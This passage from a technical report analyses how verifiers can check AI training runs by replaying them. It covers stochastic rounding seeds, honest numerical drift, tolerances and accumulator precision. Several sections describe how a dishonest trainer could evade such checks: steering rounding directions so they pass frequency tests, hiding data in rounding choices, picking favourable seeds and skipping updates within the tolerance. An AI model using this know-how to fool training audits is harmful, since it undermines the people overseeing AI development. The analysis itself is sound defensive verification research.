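| 5 | 1.7 s² | 0.37 s² | 4.6 |
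| 20 | 6.7 s² | 2.9 s² | 2.3 |
| 100 | 33 s² | 16 s² | 2.1 |

Sharing the draws thus reduces the mean square difference by a factor of thousands in an operation-level check. The reduction is only about twofold in an end-to-end check, so a tolerance on the root-mean-square difference could shrink by only about 30% there. These figures come from the model, not from measurements. They depend on the same simplifications as before and on the assumption that every rounding is stochastic and has the same step.

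In a real 4-bit recipe, the gain from sharing draws is probably smaller still when the verifier compares whole training steps. The forward pass rounds to nearest, so the activations of two runs on different equipment diverge before the first gradient is rounded, and the seed has no effect on that part of the discrepancy. But if the two runs' arithmetic matches exactly, d is zero at every rounding, and sharing the draws removes the discrepancy completely.

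The gradient errors that Wang and colleagues measured suggest how large the discrepancy from independent draws can be. In their 12-layer model, stochastic rounding to 8-bit integers produced an error relative to bfloat16 of 11% in the gradient that the top layer passed back, and the error reached 57% by the bottom layer. It grew about fivefold, while independent errors would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 over 12 layers, so the simple model that assumes independence may underestimate the growth in a backward pass.

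The corresponding error in the bottom layer's weight gradient was 46%. If two runs had independent errors of this size, their gradients would differ by about 65% of the gradient's size after a single step from the same weights and data. The test used one scale for each gradient tensor, which is coarse for small values, so recipes with a separate scale for each block might do better. Even so, with errors this large, a verifier that compared only the overall size of the difference would have little chance of detecting a modest change to a single weight gradient.

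### Rounding at the end of a sum or inside it

The calculations so far assume that the chip finishes a sum in a wide accumulator, then stochastically rounds the total to a narrower format. Nvidia's and AMD's recent chips work this way, according to El Arar and colleagues, and software supplies the random bits for each conversion. Each output needs only one draw, which the software can tie to the output's position in the tensor. The random number generator that Wang and colleagues use gives identical thresholds under several ways of splitting a model across chips. A trainer and a verifier that split the model differently could therefore use the same draws, leaving only the small difference d between their totals.

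Replaying the draws is harder if the chip also rounds stochastically inside the sum. Graphcore's chips can apply stochastic rounding to the result of each addition or multiplication. El Arar and colleagues describe an experimental design that multiplies 8-bit numbers and rounds stochastically as it adds each product to a 12-bit accumulator. A sum of 4,096 products then involves about 4,096 random roundings instead of one.

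In such a sum, using the same random numbers helps fully only if both parties also add the products in the same order. Otherwise, the hundredth draw, for example, rounds two unrelated partial sums. If the accumulator's step stays the same throughout the sum, the typical differences are:

| Draws and order of addition | Mean square difference after n roundings | Root-mean-square difference for n = 4,096 |
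|---|---|---|
| Different draws | n·s²/3 | 37 steps |
| Same draws, different order | n·s²/6 | 26 steps |
| Same draws, same order and inputs | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier adds in a different order from the trainer, sharing a seed only halves the mean square difference, even in an operation-level check. To gain more from the shared seed, the verifier would need a chip that adds in the same order as the trainer's, or software that reproduces the sum one addition at a time.

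## How differences build up over a training run

A numerical difference between two honest runs affects a single answer in inference, but in training it changes the weights that every later step starts from. Over a long run, two honest trainers can end up with weights almost as different as if they had used different random seeds. Verifiers therefore need to check training in short segments, each restarted from a saved copy of the trainer's model.

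### Where a training step rounds

Developers usually train large language models in mixed precision, which combines narrow formats for the matrix multiplications with wider ones for values that build up over time. The forward pass rounds the inputs of each multiplication to the narrow format and then rounds the output. The backward pass does the same with the gradients. The training software then adds up the gradients, first over the small batches that each chip handles in turn and then across machines. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, updates its running averages of past gradients, then changes the weights and rounds them to their storage format.

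Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a 1.6-billion-parameter model that they built so that outsiders could replay its training exactly. Its formats differ from those in Nvidia's 4-bit recipe:

| Values | Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to most matrix multiplications | NVFP4 | 8-bit integers |
| Sums inside those multiplications | FP32 | 32-bit integers |
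| Gradient sums across machines | FP32 | FP32 |
| Optimiser's running averages | FP32 | FP32 |
| Stored weights | FP32 | bfloat16 |

Nvidia keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. Each training step converts these weights to narrower formats for the calculations but adds the update to the master copy. Open-1B has no master copy. Its optimiser widens each bfloat16 weight to FP32, applies the update and rounds the result back to bfloat16.

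Some sums use less precision than FP32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* uses bfloat16 to combine partial results from chips that share a layer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) adds up gradients in bfloat16 during post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, although the optimiser keeps FP32 copies. Every addition in a bfloat16 sum rounds to that format, so reordering the sum can change the result by a whole bfloat16 step, far more than the few millionths typical of FP32.

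### A weight that moves in only one run

Suppose two runs store a weight of 1.0 in bfloat16, where round-to-nearest discards any increase up to half a step, 2⁻⁸ or 0.00390625. If one run computes an update of 0.003906 and the other 0.003907, the weight stays put in the first and moves a whole step in the second. Repeating the same updates makes matters worse:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Each update | 0.003906 | 0.003907 |
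| bfloat16 weight after 1 update | 1 | 1.0078125 |
| bfloat16 weight after 100 updates | 1 | 1.78125 |
| FP32 master weight after 100 updates | 1.3906 | 1.3907 |

Without a master copy, Run A loses every update and Run B doubles every one. With a master copy, the two weights end only 0.0001 apart. The bfloat16 copies used in the calculations still differ after the first update but agree again after the second, when both master weights are close to 1.0078. The master copy makes the difference temporary, but it has already affected one step's gradients.

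Real updates are usually much smaller than this. Open-1B's learning rate, which largely sets the size of its updates, ended at 0.000045. Under round-to-nearest, an update of that size cannot change a bfloat16 weight larger than 1/64. If the weights had kept their initial spread, about 40% of them would have been too large to change.

Such lost updates add rounding error but no honest discrepancy, because both runs lose them. The runs disagree only when an update is very close to half a step. The d/s rule for flips doesn't apply to the stored weights, because they start each update exactly on a bfloat16 value instead of at a random position between two.

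### Adam and gradients near zero

Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient g, and v, the average squared gradient. At each training step it calculates:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- change in the weight = −α·m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Open-1B uses β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a peak α of 0.00045. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to compensate. In the first training step, this scaling makes m equal to g and v equal to g². The weight then moves up or down by about α whatever the size of the gradient, unless the gradient's magnitude is close to ε or smaller.

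A gradient can be near zero because many large terms almost cancel, and changing the order of addition can then change its sign. Suppose a weight's gradient is 10⁻⁷ in one run and −10⁻⁷ in the other. In the first training step, Adam moves the weight by 0.91α in opposite directions in the two runs, where α is the learning rate. The two values are then 1.8α apart, or 8 × 10⁻⁴ at Open-1B's peak learning rate. Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, would put them only 9 × 10⁻¹¹ apart. Training normally starts with a lower learning rate, so the actual difference in the first steps is smaller.

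The same can happen later to a weight whose gradients have been near zero for so long that both averages have decayed to almost nothing. With Open-1B's settings, the first much larger gradient moves the weight by about 0.45α, whatever the gradient's size. For most weights, the averages still reflect earlier gradients and a new gradient makes up only a tenth of m, so a difference in that gradient initially has a limited effect on the update.

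### How far honest runs drift

Each training step adds new differences to those it inherits. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured the result by training 1-billion-parameter language models several times with the same seed, code, settings and type of GPU. The software's deterministic settings were off. The distances below are relative to the overall size of the weights:

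| Runs compared | Training steps | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed | 1 | 0.0000025 |
| Same seed | 100 | 0.019 |
| Same seed | 69,369 (complete run) | 1.32 |
| Different seeds | 69,369 (complete run) | 1.42 |

Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be about 1.41 apart, so by the end, two honest runs with the same seed were only slightly more alike than two runs with different seeds. An end-to-end tolerance wide enough for the honest pair would accept almost any model of the same size. Matching the equipment made little difference, since a run on another type of GPU with different library versions finished 1.34 away.

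If each of the first 100 steps had added a difference as large as the first, all in the same direction, the distance at step 100 would have been 0.00025. The measured distance was 76 times larger. The learning rate usually rises early in training, which probably accounts for some of the growth, so these figures do not measure compounding alone.

The models' quality hardly changed. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on unseen text stayed within 0.011 of the average of three earlier runs. But loss is also a poor basis for checking. With smaller, 150-million-parameter models, the researchers had planned to accept a rerun if its results on each of eleven sets of text were within 1% of the original's, but the largest difference was 4.7%. When they trained the same model again for 7,500 steps, the largest gap between their own two runs ranged from 2.6% to 15.6%, depending on when they measured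 it.

Training runs can drift apart even when every random choice is seeded. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) trains language models with one-bit weights and draws all its random numbers in a documented order from one seeded generator. Stable reruns still differ in loss by up to about 0.02 nats because the GPU does not always add numbers in the same order.

Undeclared low precision can have an effect of similar size. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test, the NVFP4 run's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of training, which is 0.01 to 0.03 nats for a loss between 1 and 3 nats. A verifier who compared only the losses could easily miss a trainer that used FP4 after agreeing to use FP8. These studies do not measure how far apart the final losses of two honest FP8 or FP4 runs would be.

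Training runs drift apart only after an initial difference, which some trainers prevent. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights when they repeated FP32 training on the same type of GPU. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train deterministically, even though this can slow the attention calculation by up to 37.9%. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ByteDance training runs whose losses were identical through step 3,080. A bug then corrupted a few rows of a table of weights in one run, and the losses differed by 0.00001 at the next step.

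### Tolerances on the distance between weights

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes an early scheme for checking training in segments. The trainer saves the weights every k training steps and records which data it used. The verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the segment if the distance between its weights and the trainer's next saved copy is below a tolerance. To save computation, it checks only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data.

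Jia and colleagues tested how well a verifier could reproduce the training of a small image classifier, ResNet-20, with checkpoints in FP32. They divided each error by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means the reproduced model is as far from the original as an independently trained one would be. Reproducing the whole run of 78,000 training steps gave an error of 0.955. Deterministic settings reduced this to 0.569, while reproducing one step at a time gave 0.001. The language models trained in 2026 drifted by nearly the same proportion over a full run, with the same-seed pair finishing at 93.5% of the distance between models with different seeds.

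Even an error of 0.001 can add up over a training run, because the verifier starts each new segment from the trainer's own saved copy and allows the same error again at every step. If a dishonest trainer could use the full allowance in the same direction each time, 1,000 steps would cover the distance between two independently trained models. Srivastava and colleagues cite several later studies that forged proofs of learning or made the checks fail, and they attribute the weakness to the errors that the scheme must tolerate.

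The choice of tolerance can make the problem worse. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few weight updates. A trainer could then skip an update of average size or less and still pass a check of a single training step. Checking the largest changes first gives only partial protection, because a skipped update shows up as a small change.

Zhou and colleagues add that no single tolerance suits every part of a model. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit but indicate a serious bug in a normalisation constant. A loose tolerance can also hide small, steady errors, such as a gradient that is missing a few rows. A verifier should set separate tolerances for different tensors and check the differences for consistent patterns as well as overall size.

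### How long a segment should be

The trainer should publish a hash of each checkpoint before the verifier chooses which segments to replay. This commits the trainer to the checkpoints without revealing them. Each checkpoint must hold everything that affects the next training step, including the optimiser's averages, the position in the data and any history of scaling factors.

Longer segments need fewer checkpoints. Open-1B's weights and Adam averages take up 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 GB in all. An FP32 master copy raises this to 12 bytes, which comes to 144 GB for a 12-billion-parameter model like Nvidia's. Over a complete run, the storage would be roughly:

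| Training steps per segment | Open-1B | Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 TB | 245,000 TB |
| 100 | 13 TB | 2,400 TB |
| 1,000 | 1.3 TB | 245 TB |
| 10,000 | 0.13 TB | 24 TB |

But longer segments also need a looser tolerance. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, checking the first training step alone would have required a tolerance above 0.0000025, and a single check at the end of the first 100 steps would have required one above 0.019. Checking those 100 steps one at a time would have allowed a total deviation of only about 0.00025.

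Checking a run in shorter segments can leave more room for cheating. If honest differences were independent and did not feed back into later gradients, they would grow with the square root of the segment's length. A 100-step segment would then need 10 times the tolerance of a single step, while 100 single-step checks would allow a total difference of 100 times that tolerance. The verifier therefore needs to measure how honest differences grow at several points in the run.

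A tolerance also needs to be based on more than one pair of honest runs. For its post-training experiments, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* set the tolerance at 1.25 times the largest difference in loss between two reference runs over 50 steps. It then tested running two training jobs at once on the same GPUs, which should not have changed the calculation. Four of six such runs failed the check, including both that used the reference settings. One reference pair was not enough to tell whether sharing the GPUs had affected training or the tolerance was too tight.

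Short segments also let a verifier check more places in the run with the same amount of computation. Suppose a trainer cheats during one unbroken stretch that makes up 1% of training, and the verifier can replay 1,000 training steps. Ten random segments of 100 steps have about a 10% chance of overlapping that stretch. A hundred segments of 10 steps have a 63% chance, and 1,000 single steps are almost certain to include part of it.

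A trainer that can reproduce its own run exactly can offer single-step checks without storing every checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues save a checkpoint of Open-1B every 100 steps but publish a hash for every step. A trainer that did the same could recompute any intermediate checkpoint on its original equipment when the verifier asked for it, and the verifier could check the result against the published hash. The verifier could then replay the next step on different equipment, using the tolerance for a single step.

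For a single step, comparing gradients works better than comparing weights. When β₁ is 0.9, the new gradient contributes only a tenth of m and the rest comes from the agreed checkpoint, so using the wrong data has less effect on the weights. The verifier can recover the trainer's gradient from two consecutive checkpoints, apart from a little FP32 rounding, by subtracting 0.9 times the old m from the new m and dividing the result by 0.1. It can then compare that gradient directly with its own.

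### When the rounding draws are not shared

Stochastic rounding stops small updates from vanishing, but if the trainer and verifier draw different random numbers, it can make short segments almost useless for comparing weights. In the earlier example, a bfloat16 weight of 1 should rise by 0.0001 at every training step, so it has a 1.3% chance each time of jumping to the next bfloat16 value. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the trainer's weight and the verifier's, assuming a constant update.

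| Training steps in the segment | Correct change | Honest trainer, different draws | Trainer that skipped every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.10 |

After one training step, the trainer that did nothing is closer to the verifier than the honest trainer is, because only the verifier's weight could have jumped, whereas the honest trainer's could have jumped too. The two trainers are still hard to tell apart after 100 steps. After 1,000, the skipped updates stand out, but a real run of that length would also have accumulated the other differences.

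A master copy avoids these jumps. In Nvidia's recipe, different draws affect only the gradients, so they change each update by a varying amount instead of a whole bfloat16 step. Adam reduces the effect further when both sides start from the same averages. If the two gradients differ by 65%, as the earlier 8-bit example suggested they might, Adam's running average of gradients, m, differs by only about 6.5% of the gradient's size after one training step with β₁ = 0.9. Comparing gradients instead of weights would show the full 65% difference.

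Without a master copy, the verifier could count jumps across many weights. Among a million weights like the one in the table, about 12,800 should jump in a single training step, typically varying by about 110 by chance. The verifier would easily notice if a trainer skipped the update. But an update that was 1% too large would add only about 128 jumps, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. If the verifier repeated the step with the same random draws and otherwise identical arithmetic, its results would match an honest trainer's on all million weights and differ from the other trainer's only on those 128.

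## Whether verifiers must demand committed rounding seeds

The argument for demanding a committed seed has three premises. First, parties that draw different random numbers disagree on about a third of stochastically rounded values. Second, a tolerance wide enough for that disagreement also accepts changes that the verifier wants to catch. Third, replaying the trainer's draws adds almost no work. All three largely hold for current 4-bit training, with exceptions to each. But a seed is useless unless both parties generate the same draws from it, and it offers less protection if the trainer picked it after trying many others.

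### When the verifier can do without the draws

A rounding seed makes no difference when the agreed computation rounds to nearest. Most inference rounds this way, as does the forward pass in Nvidia's 4-bit training recipe. An 8-bit training example from Google Cloud likewise enables stochastic rounding for the backward pass.

Even for gradients, the verifier doesn't have to draw random numbers. It can compute the unrounded values from agreed inputs and check that each of the trainer's results is one of the two nearest representable values on either side. Honest results pass, apart from a few where the unrounded value is so close to a representable number that the verifier's and trainer's calculations fall on opposite sides of it. If the trainer used the wrong data or left out part of a gradient, many results would be more than one rounding step from the verifier's values and fail.

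A verifier that only needs to catch such crude shortcuts can therefore do without a seed. But it needs the trainer's rounded values, because the next operation must start from them.

### What a frequency test misses

If the verifier accepts either neighbour, the trainer can choose the direction of every rounding. The verifier can limit this freedom by checking how often values round up. For example, about 30% of the values that lie 30% of the way from the lower neighbour to the upper one should round up.

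If a verifier checks a million roundings, with values spread evenly between neighbouring representable numbers, an honest trainer will round about 500,000 of them up, with a standard deviation of about 408. The verifier could easily detect a trainer that rounded an extra 1% of the values up, because that would add 10,000 to the count.

Suppose the trainer wants to push the gradient in a particular direction by raising half of the entries and lowering the other half. Among the values that lie 30% of the way from one representable number to the next, it rounds exactly 30% up, but it picks them from the entries it wants to raise. It does the same for values at all other positions.

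| | Honest trainer | Steering trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Values rounded up | 500,000, give or take 408 | 500,000 |
| Share rounded up among values 30% of the way | about 30% | 30% |
| Mean square rounding error | s²/6 | s²/6 |
| Total push in the chosen direction | 0, give or take 408 steps | 250,000 steps |

The steered values pass every frequency test, and the trainer can add some random variation if the counts look too exact. The steering matters because steered errors, unlike honest ones, accumulate when the trainer sums a weight's gradient over many tokens. A verifier that suspected a particular direction, such as one that would strengthen a known backdoor, could easily detect steering in that direction, but it cannot test every possible direction.

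A cheat could also use this freedom to hide a message, which is one of Cankaya's worries about unexplained numerical differences. A million free roundings can encode about 90 kilobytes without changing the rounding frequencies. This is most useful if the trainer stores the weights themselves with stochastic rounding, because the weights leave the data centre with the model.

With shared draws, the trainer can choose the result only where a tiny difference in the unrounded value would change it. In the earlier bfloat16 example, that was about 61 values in a million, so the largest push falls from 250,000 steps to about 61. Srivastava and colleagues consider the same kind of remaining freedom in their own scheme, which rounds to nearest. If the auditor copies the trainer's choice at n roundings, a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can choose among 2ⁿ models. They argue that the trainer still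 could not plant a backdoor of its choice, because every one of those models comes from the agreed data and settings. This argument is reasonable for the 25 or fewer copied roundings per training step that they measured, but much less so for a million roundings that the trainer can choose freely.

Programmers have already had to loosen a test tolerance because two implementations did not share their random draws. *Implements rounding mode for NVFP4 tensor* (syed-ahmed, 2025) proposed adding stochastic rounding to torchao, a PyTorch library for low-precision formats. Two versions of the code did the same conversion but used different random number generators. Tests comparing them required a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 with round-to-nearest but only 8 with stochastic rounding. If these figures are in decibels, as is usual, the permitted difference grew from 1% of the signal to about 40%.

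### The cost of replaying the draws

Wang and colleagues found that drawing a random number for each gradient value added 120 to 133 operations per value on Google's TPU v5p chips. These operations run on the chip's vector unit, which is far slower than its matrix multiplication unit. A full training step of Llama 3.1 8B in 8-bit integers took 3,350 milliseconds with stochastic rounding, 14% longer than the 2,926 milliseconds with round-to-nearest. Part of the increase arose because the stochastic version rounded each gradient twice, once for each backward multiplication.

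But the trainer has already accepted this overhead by choosing stochastic rounding. Making the draws replayable adds little to it if the trainer's software generates them, and the verifier bears the overhead only for the operations it samples. A trainer whose chips have a fast built-in generator would lose more speed by switching to draws that another chip can reproduce. Wang and colleagues also show that trainers can reduce the overhead by using one random threshold for all the values of a token. With a correction for the errors this introduces, the model trained as well as with separate draws, and training steps were about 1.11 times as fast for the three ordinary models they tested.

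*DiFR* offers a working precedent from inference, in which the provider and verifier share the seed for choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98% of tokens then match. Sharing the seed doesn't increase the provider's running costs, because the serving program vLLM already accepts a seed as a standard setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test detects when a provider uses the wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. Without a shared seed, the verifier would have to use cross-entropy, which is easier to fool and needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some kinds of cheating, such as quantization.

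The precedent also shows that sharing a seed isn't enough. When Karvonen and colleagues generated text with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, they had to write code to reproduce vLLM's sampling.

### Which draw goes with which value

The parties need to agree on the random number generator, since different generators produce unrelated draws from the same seed. In syed-ahmed's tests, the same seed always gave identical bits within each version of the code, but different results between the two versions. Even with a single generator, Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's `torch.randn` gave varying results for long inputs with the same seed. They wrote their own version because GPT-2's training used the function for dropout, which switches off random parts of a model.

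The parties also need a rule that assigns a draw to each value. Many generators produce draws in sequence, so the draw a value receives depends on how many came before it. If each GPU thread takes the next draw when it is ready, or each tile (the piece of a matrix that one group of threads handles) has its own sequence, changing the chip or layout will change which value receives which draw. One extra draw would also shift the assignment of all later draws in the sequence.

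A counter-based generator avoids this by calculating each draw directly from a key and a position number. *fp4 train*, a small program for 4-bit training, calculates each draw from the seed, the training step and the value's overall index. Wang and colleagues use Threefry, which is also counter-based.

The position must identify more than a place within one tensor. A reviewer of syed-ahmed's proposal objected that passing only a seed to the conversion code could make it reuse random numbers. The reviewer wanted at least a starting offset too, and ideally a separate seed and offset for every rounding operation. Sharing random numbers across too many values can make training much worse. When Wang and colleagues used one threshold for every value in a text sequence, without a correction, the final loss was 6.24, compared with 4.93 for independent draws.

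Leaving out the training step would also be harmful. With fresh draws, the earlier bfloat16 weight of 1 has a 1.3% chance of moving one bfloat16 step at each update. If the draws never changed, 98.7% of such weights would stay at 1 forever, and the rest would move one bfloat16 step at every update. The agreement should therefore identify each draw by the training step, layer, tensor, multiplication and position of the value. It should also specify how the training software sets and advances its random state. syed-ahmed suggested reviewing how Nvidia's Transformer Engine does this, to make sure users have full control over it.

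Finally, the verifier should confirm that the software used the agreed kind of rounding. One version of the torchao code contained a wrong constant that sent every conversion to the stochastic branch, even when the user had asked for round-to-nearest.

### How many random bits

A chip commonly rounds stochastically by adding a random whole number to the digits it is about to discard. If the addition carries into the digits that it keeps, the value rounds up. El Arar and colleagues compare how many random bits different designs use when they convert from FP32:

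| Design | To FP16 | To bfloat16 | To E4M3 | To E5M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 13 | 16 | up to 16 | up to 16 |
| AMD MI300 | not offered | not offered | 20 | 21 |
| Graphcore | 13 to 24 | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Intel patent | 13 | 16 | not specified | 21 |

Nvidia's and AMD's instructions take the random bits as an input, so software could give both chips the same numbers. El Arar and colleagues warn that the results may still differ, because the chips use different numbers of random bits. How often they differ depends on which bits each chip uses. Suppose one chip uses 16 bits and the other uses the same 16 followed by four more. If both discard any digits beyond their random bits, they disagree on only about seven values in a million. But if one takes the last 16 bits of a 32-bit number and the other takes the last 20, their leading bits, which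 matter most, are unrelated, and the chips would disagree on a third of the values.

One Nvidia instruction rounds four values with a single 32-bit random number, but El Arar and colleagues found no documentation of how the two halves of that number apply to the two pairs of values.

Graphcore's chips generate the random bits for stochastic rounding internally. A verifier with other hardware would have to imitate the generator and know the order in which the chip used its output. Google's Ironwood TPU also has built-in stochastic rounding, but El Arar and colleagues could not find details of how it works.

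Some designs have no seed for the trainer to reveal. An Nvidia patent describes a separate random number generator for each block of data, seeded from the block's position or the layer of the network. This suits a verifier well, provided the random numbers also change with the training step. Two other designs take the random bits from the data. Huawei's proposal uses the last 14 bits of an FP32 number, and a patent from the networking company Mellanox uses simple logic gates inside a network switch to combine bits of the data.

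If a chip takes its rounding bits from the data, a verifier can reproduce those bits reliably only if its unrounded data match the chip's exactly. Suppose two honest totals between 2 and 4 differ by 2⁻²⁰, or four FP32 steps, and are rounded to E5M2. With a shared seed, about one rounding in 524,000 would differ. If the chip instead adds the last 14 bits of each total, unscrambled, as the random number for rounding, about one in 2,000 would differ, because a small change in the total changes that number much more. Scrambling the bits first could bring the rate close to one in three.

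### Three variants in the draft standard

The way a chip handles digits beyond its random bits can also change the result. IEEE (2026) defines three variants in the June version of P3109, its draft standard for machine-learning arithmetic. Let q be the value's position between its two neighbours, N the number of random bits and R a random whole number from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. Each variant rounds away from zero under the following condition:

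- StochasticA: ⌊2ᴺq⌋ + R ≥ 2ᴺ
- StochasticB: ⌊2ᴺ⁺¹q⌋ + 2R + 1 ≥ 2ᴺ⁺¹
- StochasticC: (2ᴺq rounded to the nearest whole number, with ties to even) + R ≥ 2ᴺ

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. With only two random bits, the chances of rounding away from zero are:

| Position q | Exact stochastic rounding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 12.5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
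| 0.625 | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

StochasticA is the simplest, but it rounds towards zero too often. In *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) calculate that its average bias with N random bits is half a step divided by 2ᴺ, or an eighth of a step with two bits. When they trained a 350-million-parameter language model with 8-bit weights, the loss fell and then diverged with StochasticA, while the other two variants converged. StochasticB removes the bias when the input can take any value, but leaves a small bias when the input is a low-precision number. StochasticC corrects that as well.

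For verification, the question is how often two variants disagree when they receive the same R. For A and C, the average rate is 1 in 2ᴺ⁺¹. The next table compares this with other mismatches, for a million values spread evenly between their neighbours:

| What differs between the parties | Values that round differently, per million |
|---|---|
| Generator, or assignment of draws to values | 333,000 |
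| Variant A or C, with 2 random bits | 125,000 |
| Variant A or C, with 4 random bits | 31,000 |
| Variant A or C, with 16 random bits | 8 |
| 16 or 20 random bits, with the same leading bits | 7 |
| Only the order of addition, in the earlier bfloat16 example | 61 |

The agreement must name the variant if there are only a few bits. With 16 or more, the choice barely matters, and a tolerance for ordinary numerical differences would cover it.

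P3109 could eventually make this easier, because a chip that offers one of the defined operations must return exactly the defined result. A vendor can offer an approximate version only under another name, and must declare how many representable values it can be off by. But the standard's minimum requirements call only for round-to-nearest, so a compliant chip need not offer stochastic rounding. *Discussion on Rounding (IEEE P3109)*, a set of slides for the working group, raised the question of whether the standard should fix the number of bits and the generator. The June draft fixes neither, and also leaves the quality of the random bits open. It warns against using it for compliance purposes yet. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*, by the standard's three editors (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026), still described the standard as a draft in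 October. For now, the parties would have to write these details into their own agreement.

### Who chooses the seed, and when

A trainer that can choose its seed can try many and keep the one whose rounding errors suit it best. This gives it much less control than choosing every rounding. In the example with a million values, the best of 1,000 seeds would typically push the gradient about 1,300 steps in the chosen direction, and the best of a million seeds about 2,000. That is less than 1% of the 250,000 steps the trainer could achieve by choosing every rounding.

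The danger grows if the trainer can pick a new seed for every training step. If it tries 1,000 seeds at each of 1,000 training steps, the pushes all point the same way and add up to about 1.3 million steps, while honest rounding would typically total about 13,000 in one direction or the other. If a single seed had to cover all 1,000 training steps, the best of 1,000 seeds would total only about 42,000, and the trainer would have to repeat all of those training steps for each seed it tried. The agreement should therefore require one seed for the whole run, with every draw derived from it.

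A committed seed does not rule out such a search, because the trainer could have tried the run with many seeds before publishing the hash. The seed should therefore depend on something the trainer cannot predict or control. The trainer could first commit to its code, data order, starting weights and a secret random number. The verifier would then send a second random number, and the seed would be a hash of the two. A public source that releases random numbers at fixed times could supply the second number instead of the verifier.

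The order matters because a trainer that knew the seed first could adjust the data or starting weights to suit it. The agreement should also require the trainer to continue from the last checkpoint after a hardware fault, with the same seed and position numbers. Otherwise, a trainer that disliked its early results could report a fault and start again with a new seed.

### Committing to the rounded tensors instead

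The trainer could also commit to the rounded tensors themselves. The verifier would use them as the inputs to the next operation, so different random draws would no longer cause discrepancy there. This works with any random number generator, even an undocumented one inside a chip.

Storage is the main obstacle. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward blocks have about 4.3 trillion gradient values per training step, and the recipe rounds each of them twice. If all of these blocks used NVFP4, the trainer would need roughly:

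| What the trainer stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One seed | 32 bytes for the whole run |
| A hash of each rounded gradient tensor | 3.6 KB per training step, or 6 GB for the run |
| The direction of each rounding, at one bit each | 1.1 TB per training step |
| The rounded gradients and their scales | 4.8 TB per training step |
| The same gradients for one 8,192-token sequence in one block | 240 MB |

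Recording only the rounding directions, as in Srivastava and colleagues' log, saves less than it might seem. Their log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per training step of only 512 tokens. Their auditor needs hardly any of those entries under round-to-nearest, but it would have to copy nearly the whole log under stochastic rounding, because both directions are legitimate for almost every value.

Storing only the hashes is practical if the trainer recomputes tensors on request, as it could with checkpoints. But the trainer must repeat its random draws to recompute a tensor exactly, so it has to keep the seed anyway. Giving that seed to the verifier adds no further burden and lets the verifier detect steered rounding, which a hash of the rounded tensor cannot do. Hashes alone are the better choice only when the verifier cannot reproduce the trainer's random number generator, and the verifier must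 then accept that the trainer could have steered the rounding.

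## Whether verifiers must demand higher-precision accumulation

A wider accumulator reduces the difference between two honest computations of the same sum, so a verifier that checks one operation at a time can use a tighter tolerance. It helps little when the verifier compares final outputs or weights, because the remaining rounding differences cascade through later operations. Recent chips already sum FP8 and FP4 products at about FP32 precision, so requiring higher-precision accumulation matters mainly for older chips and for sums that software keeps in bfloat16.

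### How a chip adds products

A number format such as FP8 describes the values a model stores, not how the chip adds them. An FP8 matrix multiplication reads FP8 numbers, sums their products in an accumulator and writes the total in bfloat16 or FP32. Two chips can take the same inputs and write their outputs in the same format but have accumulators of different widths.

Chip makers seldom document these details. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked them out by feeding the chips specially chosen numbers. They then built software models and refined them until they matched the hardware bit for bit on large sets of random inputs. For most formats, tensor cores (the matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's chips) add products in blocks:

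1. The chip multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. It lines all the numbers up with that exponent, keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point and drops the rest.
4. It adds what remains as whole numbers, which causes no further error and gives the same result in any order.
5. It converts the sum back to floating point, drops any digits that don't fit, and carries the result into the next block.

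The order of addition within a block therefore doesn't affect the total, but the assignment of products to blocks can. Suppose the chip keeps 13 bits after the binary point and the products are 1, 2⁻¹⁴ and 2⁻¹⁴. If all three are in one block, both small products are lost and the total is 1. If the two small products are in an earlier block, they first add up to 2⁻¹³, which is just large enough to be kept, and the total is 1 + 2⁻¹³. With 25 bits, both groupings give 1 + 2⁻¹³.

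The table shows how many digits after the point each chip keeps when it lines up the products, and the largest number of products in a block. The AMD MI100 figures come from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

| Chip | FP16 or bfloat16 inputs | FP8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
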